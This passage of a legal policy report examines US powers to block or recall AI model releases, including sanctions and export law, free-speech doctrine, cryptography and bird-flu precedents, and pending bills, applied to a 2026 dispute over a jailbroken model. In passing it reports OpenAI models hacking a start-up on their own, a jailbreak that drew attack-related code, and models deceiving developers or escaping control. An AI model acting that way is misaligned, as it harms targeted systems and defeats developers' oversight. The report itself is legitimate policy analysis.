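The main American sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), lets the President "prevent or prohibit" a wide range of transactions by anyone under US jurisdiction. An asset freeze can take effect as soon as the Treasury Department announces it, which makes the law attractive to officials who want to act quickly.

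The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. This is seldom much of an obstacle because courts rarely question such declarations. President Obama declared an emergency over hacking from abroad in 2015, and later presidents renewed it. An official might justify an order against a model capable of hacking as a response to the same threat. A developer could object that the danger came from its own model, built in California, but the government would say that the people likely to misuse it were abroad.

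The act's foreign-interest requirement is more of a problem, because the President can generally act only on property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". Courts have read that phrase broadly. In Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill (2002), a federal appeals court let the government freeze an Illinois charity's assets because foreigners stood to benefit from them. The government might similarly cite a developer's foreign shareholders or contracts with customers abroad.

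A court that accepted the shareholder argument would let the President control almost any large American company, since most have some foreign investors. Judges would probably look for a closer connection between the foreign interest and the threat. A contract with a customer in Russia has one, and the government could prohibit that contract without affecting the rest of the launch. If the developer served only Americans and had no foreign owners, the act would give the President little basis for blocking the launch.

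The protection for informational materials that Legion LegalTech invoked comes from this act. The provision, known as the Berman Amendment, has barred the President since 1988 from restricting imports or exports of such materials "directly or indirectly". Congress broadened it in 1994 to cover materials in any format.

Courts have applied the amendment to TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In August 2020 Trump used his emergency powers to prohibit transactions with ByteDance, and the Commerce Department told American companies to stop distributing and hosting the app. The government argued that it was restricting business services, not videos. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions anyway, because the videos were informational materials and the restrictions would have stopped people from sharing them. President Biden withdrew Trump's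 orders in 2021. In 2024 Congress passed a new statute to force a sale of TikTok.

An AI developer could argue that ordering cloud companies to stop hosting its model is the same kind of indirect restriction. The argument is stronger for a model that people use to write essays than for one that writes attack code. The TikTok orders also targeted a foreign-owned app, so the government had a much stronger claim that a foreign interest was involved than it would have against Anthropic or OpenAI.

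The Supreme Court took a narrower view of the act on February 20, 2026, in Learning Resources v. Trump. Trump had used the act's power to "regulate" importation to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The Court held 6–3 that this power does not include imposing tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the act lists many powers but does not mention duties or taxes, and that no earlier president had used it to impose them.

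The tariff decision does not directly protect a developer, because IEEPA mentions prohibiting transactions, which fits a ban better than a tariff. But the justices would not stretch an emergency law just because the President considered the emergency serious, so a developer would cite the case against a broad reading of "any interest". It could make that argument under the Administrative Procedure Act, because IEEPA lacks the exemption that protects export control decisions.

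### Executive Order 13873 and foreign models

In May 2019, Trump used IEEPA to create a more specialised power over foreign technology. Executive Order 13873 lets the Commerce Secretary prohibit people in the United States from buying, importing, installing or using information technology designed, made or supplied by a company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The transaction must also pose an undue or unacceptable risk to national security. The department's list of adversaries includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

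The 2024 ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software was the first time the department used this power against a single company. Officials sent Kaspersky a preliminary decision and considered its reply. Their final decision stopped new sales in July and software updates at the end of September. In January 2025 the department used the same power to issue a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars.

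For a model from a Chinese company such as DeepSeek, this authority is the closest existing law comes to a power to block a public launch. The department could prohibit the company from offering the model to Americans and prohibit American cloud companies from hosting it. The prohibition could also cover installing and using copies of the weights, though the department would have little chance of finding every copy. People who used the model would probably cite the Berman Amendment, which applies because the order depends on IEEPA.

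A model that an American company trains itself does not qualify, however dangerous it is. Cases in which an American company builds on foreign work would be harder. If a start-up in Texas retrained a DeepSeek model and launched it under a new name, the government could argue that a Chinese company had designed the underlying technology, and the start-up would reply that the finished model was its own. The start-up's argument would be stronger the more it had changed the model, but the regulations do not say how much retraining is enough.

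### The major questions doctrine

A government lawyer might argue that one of these statutes gives a general power to license AI models. That argument would face the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out most fully in West Virginia v. EPA (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act to push electricity companies from coal towards gas and renewable energy. The Court held, by six votes to three, that an agency claiming such an extraordinary power must show "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of the statute.

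Judges look for signs that an agency's claim of power is extraordinary, such as very large economic and political effects, reliance on an old statute that nobody had used that way, a subject outside the agency's expertise, or a past decision by Congress not to grant the power. In FDA v. Brown & Williamson (2000), for instance, the Supreme Court ruled against the Food and Drug Administration, which had claimed authority over tobacco after decades of saying that it had none, while Congress had passed separate laws on cigarettes.

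A federal licence for AI models would show most of these signs. Large parts of the economy use AI models, and regulating them is a leading political issue. The Defense Production Act is more than 75 years old, and no president has used it to require approval of software before sale. Members of Congress have proposed approval systems for AI, but Congress has not enacted one. Courts should be careful with that evidence, because bills fail for many reasons. A lawyer who relied on the word "allocate" or on a shareholder in Singapore would struggle to show clear authorisation.

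An order against one model is less open to challenge under the doctrine. The government would argue that it had made a decision about one product, not created a licensing system. That argument would be less convincing if officials sent similar orders to several developers, or if developers began waiting for clearance because they expected an order.

The major questions doctrine can also limit the conditions the government sets as a buyer. In 2021 President Biden relied on a 1949 procurement law to require that employees of federal contractors be vaccinated against Covid-19. A federal appeals court in Atlanta applied the doctrine in 2022 and held that the law probably did not let the President set health rules for so much of the workforce. The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in 2023, but its decision no longer counts as precedent because the dispute ended. A single Pentagon contract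 that restricts launches probably would not raise a major question, but a requirement in every federal AI contract might, because it would begin to work as a rule for the industry.

The government replies that Congress deliberately uses broad language when it gives the President powers over national security, because nobody can list threats in advance. Justice Kavanaugh made this argument in 2025 and again in his tariff case dissent, which Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined. The three would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs at all.

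The Court split on this point in the tariff case. Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied the doctrine to an emergency statute and rejected the argument that foreign affairs exempted the tariffs from it. The three other justices in the majority said that an ordinary reading of the statute was enough and did not rely on the doctrine. Only three justices have endorsed using the doctrine in this setting, and three have rejected it.

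Roberts stressed that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports, and that the President has no such power of his own in peacetime. Congress also has the power to regulate commerce within the United States, so his reasoning would probably extend to an order that stopped Americans from using an American model. It would be harder to apply to an order that cut off only foreign military users, because the President has constitutional powers of his own in that area.

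## Earlier voluntary reviews of cryptography and bird flu research, and the free speech limit

Officials asked scientists to hold back dangerous technical work decades before the disputes over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. In cryptography and bird flu research, as in AI, the review was voluntary, but governments could also use export licensing laws. The cryptography dispute also led to the main American decisions on whether computer code is speech, and a developer challenging an order on free speech grounds would start from them.

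### The NSA's review of cryptography papers

In the 1970s, university researchers began publishing encryption methods strong enough to worry the NSA, which until then had faced little outside competition. In July 1977, an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned a professional engineering society that papers at an upcoming conference might violate arms export regulations. The agency said he had acted on his own.

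In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told President Carter's science adviser that the regulations could not require a licence to publish privately developed cryptographic ideas without violating the First Amendment.

In February 1981, a study group of academics and an NSA lawyer, convened by the American Council on Education, recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send the NSA their manuscripts before publication. The agency could ask for changes or ask an author not to publish, and an advisory committee would consider disagreements. Authors could refuse. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented because he thought the NSA had not shown a need for any restraint.

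The best-known test came in 1989, when Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle describing two new ciphers, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers had passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it to an internet discussion group, and the NSA had no way to get it back.

### Licences for encryption software

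The government controlled software much more strictly. Exporters of encryption programs needed a licence from the State Department until the end of 1996, when President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

The rules could treat the same text differently depending on the medium. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Philip Karn, that he could freely export a cryptography textbook containing printed source code. When he asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, the department told him the disk needed a licence. Karn sued. A federal judge in Washington held in 1996 that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the department's decision to list the disk as a munition. The judge did consider Karn's First Amendment claim but rejected it.

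Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, was more successful. Rozenshtein recounted in a 2024 Lawfare essay that the State Department refused Bernstein permission to share the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle, and the academic paper describing it. Bernstein relied on the First Amendment for much the same reason an AI developer might. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explained that courts almost never reviewed export decisions, so a constitutional claim was about the only way to get a hearing.

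Bernstein won in the district court, and on May 6, 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one. *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* described the regulations as a "prepublication licensing" scheme. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a licence on vague national security grounds, and applicants had no real way to challenge a refusal in court. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he saw source code mainly as a tool for making a computer encrypt data. The majority limited its ruling to source code and did not decide whether object code was also speech.

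On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. Writers on AI still cite the opinion often, but it no longer binds any court.

Before the rehearing, the Commerce Department changed its rules. From January 2000, people could post freely available encryption source code online without a licence if they sent the government a copy or the web address. The lawsuits were only one reason. Software companies had complained for years that foreign competitors were selling equally strong encryption, and Congress was considering bills to loosen the controls. Bernstein's case returned to the district court, which dismissed it in 2003 after government lawyers said they did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against research like his.

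Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, had a similar dispute over programs he wanted to post online for his students. In Junger v. Daley, decided on April 4, 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court added that the government has more room to regulate code because of what code can do. It sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new rules.

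Junger is still good law in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Most frontier developers are in California, where Bernstein would have been binding if the Ninth Circuit had not withdrawn it. Neither case produced a lasting decision that an export licence for code is unconstitutional.

### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it. Fouchier submitted a paper to the journal Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted a similar one to Nature.

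The US National Institutes of Health, which had funded Fouchier's work, referred his manuscript in October to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In December the board advised that both journals leave out details that could help someone make the virus. The board "had no legal authority to control the publication of the articles", according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but the journals delayed publication.

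*Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) reports that the journals' editors did not want to publish shortened papers unless someone found a way to get the missing details to scientists who needed them. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. The board reversed its advice in March after reading revised manuscripts, although a third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's. The US government accepted the new advice on April 20, according to KFF's *U.S. Gives Go-Ahead On Publication Of H5N1 Research*.

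The American decision did not clear Fouchier's paper, because the Dutch government had its own requirement. CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) shows that the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament on March 7 that sending the details outside the European Union required an export permit. This was before the board's reversal, though some accounts, including Enemark's, place the Dutch intervention after it. The EU's export regulation listed this type of virus and covered the know-how for producing it, and emailing a manuscript to Science in Washington counted as an export.

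Fouchier at first said he did not need a permit. Exporting without one was punishable by up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000, and he eventually applied "under protest" (van der Bruggen, *Gain-of-Function Debate*, 2015). The government granted the permit on April 27, and Science published the paper in June. Two Dutch ministers later acknowledged in a letter to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2015), that an export licence was the only legal means of preventing publication.

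### How the Dutch court cases ended

The Erasmus Medical Center objected to the permit requirement, and the government rejected the objection in December 2012. The center then went to court and argued that two exceptions in the EU regulation applied, one for information already in the public domain and one for basic scientific research.

On September 20, 2013, the district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It found that Fouchier had gone beyond known methods by identifying the mutations that let the virus spread, and that making an airborne virus was a practical goal. It added that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar studies would now need permits too.

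The appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015. Enemark dates the decision to June 18, van der Bruggen to June 22, and Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) to July 15. According to all three, the court reasoned that the center had applied for a permit and received it, so it had suffered no harm a court could remedy, and the lower court should never have heard the case.

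The case therefore ended without a valid ruling on whether the government could require a permit. The Dutch government (2015) told parliament in October that the decision left its export control system in place. Koos van der Bruggen, who had advised on Dutch biosecurity policy, told Arms Control Law that scientists generally assumed the requirement still applied. To contest it, a researcher would have to go to court before applying for a permit or after being refused one.

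The same could happen to an AI developer. If it gets an export licence, or negotiates until officials withdraw the order, a judge may decide there is nothing left to rule on. After a withdrawal, the developer could at least rely on FBI v. Fikre to keep the case going.

The Dutch ministers also considered how to avoid surprising a researcher so late. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed a standing committee to assess risky projects early. The ministers declined to create one and said scientists could consult their own institutions or the Foreign Ministry. They expected early advice to carry great weight, but thought officials should be able to reconsider it at each later stage as knowledge changed. So a favourable early opinion would have given a Dutch scientist about as much certainty as the voluntary review gives an American AI developer.

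Enemark thought the government needed an option between refusing a permit and allowing full publication, so he proposed a permit to send the findings to a list of named scientists. Fouchier had estimated that he could share them with more than 100 organisations and perhaps 1,000 experts. Enemark conceded that a scientist can forward a paper to anyone. The trusted partner lists for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 work in much the same way, but a developer can cut off a partner that misuses a hosted model.

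### Prior restraint and the Freedman safeguards

American courts are especially reluctant to allow prior restraint, meaning a government bar on expression before publication. In Near v. Minnesota (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a judge close a newspaper because of articles it had already printed. In 1971, the Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against such restraints.

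The presumption can be overcome. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, even though its author said he had relied on public sources. The government dropped the case six months later after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

A licensing system is a form of prior restraint because nobody may publish until an official agrees. The Supreme Court set out the conditions for one in Freedman v. Maryland (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that it would have approved the film but convicted him anyway. The Court unanimously reversed the conviction and required three safeguards:

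- The censor must decide within a short, fixed time.
- A court must be able to give a final decision promptly.
- The censor must go to court to stop the film and must prove that the law allows it to do so.

Freedman could challenge the system even though he had never applied for a licence, but the medical center in the Dutch case did not get the ruling it sought because it had applied.

Export licensing does badly on all three conditions:

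| Safeguard | Encryption rules in 1999 | Lutnick's letter of June 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short deadline | 90 days, with no limit once a case went to the President | None for the letter itself; similar 90-day rule for licence applications |
| Prompt court review | Almost none | None under the APA; constitutional claims still possible |
| Burden on the censor | Applicant had to obtain permission | Anthropic had to apply or persuade officials to withdraw the letter |

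Lutnick's letter would be hard to defend if a court treated it as a licensing system for speech. A First Amendment claim would also avoid the worst obstacles that Legion LegalTech faced. Courts usually presume that even a short loss of free speech is irreparable harm, which would make it easier to get an injunction within days.

The government would first argue that Freedman does not apply. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), which concerned permits for rallies in a park, the Supreme Court held that the full set of safeguards applies only when officials judge the content of speech. Officials would say they were concerned with what Fable 5 could do to a computer network, not with any opinion it might express. But Thomas also requires clear standards and effective court review for content-neutral permit systems. An order that rests on "unacceptable risk" and that courts can barely review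 might not meet even that lower standard, if judges applied it outside parks and streets.

### Whether weights are speech

All of this matters only if the order restricts speech. The answer could differ for a model's weights, the text it produces, and the public's access to it.

The argument against protecting weights is that people do not use them to communicate. A programmer can read Snuffle and learn how it works, whereas a frontier model's weights mean little to a human reader. Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that they work mainly as instructions to a machine. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

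On the other side, a second Lawfare essay argued that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Under that view, the government would need a compelling reason to restrict them and would have to use the least restrictive means, a test called strict scrutiny. A developer could add that researchers share weights to study how models work, much as musicians share scores in Junger's comparison.

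The pure speech argument seems too broad, since a recording of birdsong is also a model of something. Courts don't ask what a tool was made from when they decide whether using it is speech. The comparison with a musical score is stronger for weights that a developer publishes for research, but it adds little when the developer keeps its weights secret, as Anthropic does.

Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to restrict them. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs, including its object code, was speech, but upheld a ban on posting it because the ban was aimed at what the program did. Under the test for such cases, called intermediate scrutiny, a restriction must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

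### Outputs and access

A model's answers look more like ordinary speech. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, written for the advocacy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argued that two doctrines protect these answers. One is the public's right to receive information whatever its source. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The other is editorial control, which the Court applied to social media feeds in Moody v. NetChoice (2024). Barthold argued that developers make similar editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails.

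The right to receive information is a stronger argument than editorial control because it does not require a court to find a human author. It also belongs to customers, so a company like Legion could rely on it directly. Editorial control fits less well because a developer doesn't know in advance what its model will write. In a separate opinion in Moody, Justice Barrett questioned whether an AI system's decisions about what to remove would express any person's views. In May 2025, in a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

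Mark and Scher thought the First Amendment probably protects generated text when people use a model as a tool. They classified restrictions on open release or API access as prior restraints. Their position seems sound for most of what Fable 5 produced. Working attack code is a harder case, but an order that takes down the whole model also prevents people from using it to draft letters and legal briefs.

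The government's best precedent on access is TikTok v. Garland, decided in January 2025. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law forcing TikTok's sale, although the app had about 170 million American users. It assumed the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's concern about Chinese access to users' data. A developer would answer that Congress passed that law after long study and let the app continue under a new owner. Lutnick had no specific statute and no published explanation.

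The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a customer in Toronto could not bring this claim. Americans who lost access to Fable 5 could, but the government would blame Anthropic for cutting them off. Lutnick's reported remark that taking the models down was the goal would weaken that defence.

A court would probably find that a complete shutdown restricts some speech and then apply intermediate scrutiny. The result would depend heavily on whether officials could have dealt with the danger by blocking hacking requests alone.

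### Licensing that could survive a challenge

Thorlin (2026) concluded in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave only a narrow path to regulating models with downloadable weights. A month later, Vagle (2026) proposed in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that lawmakers stop waiting for courts to settle whether weights are speech, and instead build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing weights from the start.

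Freedman gives a fairly clear idea of what those protections would involve. An agency might have 30 days to examine a model, the same period as the government's access under Executive Order 14409. To stop the launch, the agency would have to sue the developer and prove the danger. A judge would see classified test results in private. The developer could launch if the agency missed its deadline or lost the case.

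These safeguards would require a judge with no technical training to assess a hacking demonstration in a few weeks. An agency might also lose a case because it could not yet prove a danger that turned out to be real. But a system without these safeguards could fail its first legal challenge, perhaps while a dangerous model was waiting for release. Anthropic accepted in June that the government should be able "to block unsafe deployments" through a transparent statutory process, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026).

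### Why a hosted model differs from a paper

After Gilmore posted Merkle's ciphers and *Science* printed the mutations Fouchier reported, no government could make them secret again. Officials who worry about a paper therefore have to act before it is published, which is the usual justification for a prior restraint.

A hosted model can be withdrawn after release, and Anthropic called the June order "recalling a commercial model". This weakens the case for blocking a launch, since officials can wait for evidence of harm before acting, though a shutdown cannot undo attacks that have already happened.

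The law of prior restraint still applies when the government acts after launch. Minnesota closed the newspaper in Near because of past issues, and the Court objected because the closure also stopped future ones. An order that shuts down a model over one jailbreak similarly stops all of its later output. But a shutdown can be temporary, as it was for Fable 5's users, who lost access for 19 days. A court might tolerate a short suspension with prompt review more readily than a permanent ban.

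Downloadable weights are like the paper in this respect, yet the administration's framework apparently exempts them from review. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that the exemption seems to cover American developers such as Meta and Reflection AI as well as Chinese ones. It attributes the exemption partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association.

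The comparison with a paper also understates what a model can do. Anyone who wanted to misuse Fouchier's findings needed a laboratory and skills that written instructions do not easily convey. A model with strong hacking abilities can do much of the work for its user. The government therefore has a better reason to restrict the model, and can more easily argue that it is restricting a tool rather than speech.

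## Bills that would create a power to block a release

Four proposals in Congress would give the government an explicit power to stop an AI model. None had become law by early December 2026. An order under such a law would have the express backing of Congress, which is the government's strongest position under Youngstown. Officials would also no longer need to argue that answering a prompt is an export.

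### Where the proposals stand

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the four bills: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Members of both parties introduced the fourth, the AI Kill Switch bill, after OpenAI models hacked the AI start-up Hugging Face on their own, without OpenAI intending it, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

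| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | AI Kill Switch bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced December 3 | Put forward by Trahan, with no Republican backer | Not yet introduced; two Democrats and one Republican | Introduced in July; not known to have advanced |
| Who could stop a model | New Commerce regulator | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security |
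| Standard | Approval needed before release | July version: "imminent catastrophic risk" | Government safety standards; "serious and immediate danger" for emergency orders | Capable of "catastrophic harm" |
| Who would test | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the company | No testing reported |
| Effect of passing | Permission to release | No approval given | One condition for release met | None reported |

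The date for the MONITOR Act comes from Schiff's press release, carried by Targeted News Service. The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version in July. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a cosponsor wanted a committee vote in September, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in committee that month. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

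*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

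State law has been one of the obstacles to these bills. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, in September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws and create a power to block unsafe models. The July FRONTIER Act would also have overridden some state rules. By December, all three main proposals left stronger state laws in place.

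### Who decides, and by what standard

The MONITOR Act would create a true licensing system, in which a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues wrote that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which is a fair comparison in the case of the GPT-5.6 preview in June.

The SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the developer's own staff, used them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require human oversight of their development.

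A separate emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Secretary could use it almost as soon as the act passed, while most other measures would start 18 months later. For over a year, the Secretary could halt models without the evaluators who are supposed to inform such decisions.

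The revised July version of Trahan's bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sets no binding safety standards. According to BillTrack50's summary, it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that such orders could also cover a company's internal use of a model.

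The July bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to either of two results in a single incident:

- death or serious injury for more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The model must also have escaped its developer's control, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or given help with a weapon, including a cyber weapon, that is not publicly available. The risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending", which gives the Secretary considerable discretion.

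The Kill Switch bill seems to have the loosest standard, because it is based on what a system can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for hacking and then sold it with safeguards. A Homeland Security official could cite that rating as evidence of capability, even if the safeguards worked. Homeland Security includes the federal cybersecurity agency, but the government's main civilian model testers work at Commerce.

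### What a passed review would be worth

An approval under the MONITOR Act would give a developer more protection than a CAISI test does now, because the Administrative Procedure Act treats an agency's approval as a licence. Before suspending a licence, an agency must normally tell the holder in writing what is wrong and allow time to fix it. It can skip both steps if the holder broke the rules wilfully or if public health or safety requires faster action. The agency could therefore reconsider an approval because of new evidence, but it would have to follow these steps or justify skipping them. Congress could write different rules into the act.

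Under existing drug law, a company needs federal approval to sell a new drug, and the Health Secretary can suspend that approval immediately if the drug poses an "imminent hazard" to public health. The company then gets an expedited hearing. In 1977 Secretary Joseph Califano used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a deadly build-up of acid in the blood. Doctors sued to keep the drug available, but a federal judge in Washington let the suspension stand.

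The July FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an outside organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to report on their risk controls at least every six months. The organisation would assess whether those controls were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Act would not give developers an approval that could be revoked. A favourable report would be useful evidence in a dispute, but the Secretary could still issue an order.

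Auditors would have reason to be strict, because Commerce would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the auditor had found the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. The White House is already moving toward external audits without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force, which deals with advanced AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

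Under the July bill, a large developer also could not operate a frontier model without filing an annual disclosure statement and paying a fee. This requirement resembles a licence but isn't one, because the statement would list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, which would give officials no safety grounds for refusing it.

Public summaries of the four proposals give no maximum length for a hold. An emergency order with no end date can become a permanent ban without anyone having to prove that one is justified. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic applied until further notice. By comparison, the Drug Enforcement Administration's emergency bans on new street drugs expire after two years unless the government extends them, which it can do only once, for up to a year.

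Courts could probably review an order under any of these proposals much more fully than Lutnick's letter. The APA applies to a federal agency unless Congress exempts it, and the summaries mention no exemption like the one in the Export Control Reform Act. The July FRONTIER Act expressly requires notice and comment for its regulations, which suggests that its drafters expected ordinary administrative law to apply. The MONITOR Act would face the most serious free speech challenge because it would bar release until officials agreed, and it may need safeguards like those in Freedman.

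A deadline is one safeguard, but it can also make a review ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal, apparently from OpenAI, for mandatory testing by CAISI before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's ability to keep up with every new model.

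A new law would not necessarily remove existing powers. If the MONITOR Act passed and the new regulator approved a model, BIS could still send the developer a letter requiring a licence for foreign users, unless Congress also limited the use of export controls. For the approval to be final, Congress would need to specify which agency's decision prevails.

### Downloadable weights

The administration's framework reportedly exempts models with downloadable weights, but the July FRONTIER Act would not. The bill covers any frontier model that a developer makes available for others to use, modify or copy. Releasing the weights of a model that was previously only hosted would count as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to publish a new safety report. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as President Biden's reporting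 rule, so a smaller open model could fall outside it even if that model were very capable at hacking.

For blocking a release, the timing of each power matters more than the definition. The MONITOR Act would require a decision before the developer published the weights, while a shutdown order under the Kill Switch bill could come too late to prevent publication. The SAFE AI draft might apply earlier than either, because its evaluators would see a model before the company's own staff began to use it.

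### The June 2026 facts under two of the bills

The dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak makes a good test of the FRONTIER and MONITOR acts.

Under the July version of the **FRONTIER Act**, Anthropic would have had to publish a safety report on Fable 5 by launch day, and an outside auditor would already have been checking its risk controls. Anthropic would not have needed anyone's approval to launch. It also would not have had to report Amazon's finding afterwards, because that was a jailbreak researchers found in a test. The bill's 72-hour reporting rule covers only stolen or altered weights, loss of control, actual catastrophic harm, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer.

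Lutnick could still have acted on what Andy Jassy told the White House. The order could have covered both Americans and foreigners, and it could have restricted only some uses of the model instead of suspending it. But Lutnick would have had to find that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic would have replied that producing repairs and test scripts for known or planted flaws does not show a risk of anything close to $1 billion in damage.

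The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Anthropic could therefore have pointed to published reports of the flaws, but not to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 having found them too. The bill also counts help with a cyber weapon only if it is "not publicly available", so Anthropic could have cited GPT-5.5 there, since anyone could buy access to it.

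Officials would have said that the danger lay in what else the jailbreak might unlock. A major cyberattack could meet the billion-dollar threshold. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017, at about $10 billion. But it is hard to call a danger "present or impending" when nobody has demonstrated it. Anthropic would probably have had the better case on the public evidence, though the government's unreleased test results could change that.

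If the APA applied, Anthropic could have demanded the evidence behind the order and asked a judge whether that evidence supported Lutnick's finding, and a letter that gave no facts would not have been enough.

Under the **MONITOR Act**, Anthropic would have needed approval before June 9, so the two sides would not have had to argue about whether officials had "not objected" to the launch. The approval might also have come later, or with conditions on who could use the model.

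After the jailbreak, the regulator would have had to suspend or change that approval. Under the APA's normal rule, Anthropic could have demanded a written explanation and time for a repair, such as the new classifier it later trained. The regulator would probably have invoked the public-safety exception and suspended the model at once, so users might still have lost Fable 5 on June 12. But Anthropic could have asked a court to lift the suspension, and the regulator would have had to show why the danger could not wait for a repair.

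Neither bill would settle a technical disagreement like this one by itself. The SAFE AI draft comes closest, because it would put government evaluators at Anthropic, and they could have tried Amazon's method on harder targets that afternoon. But if it had passed on January 1, 2026, the evaluators would probably not have started until July 2027.

### The argument over a power to block

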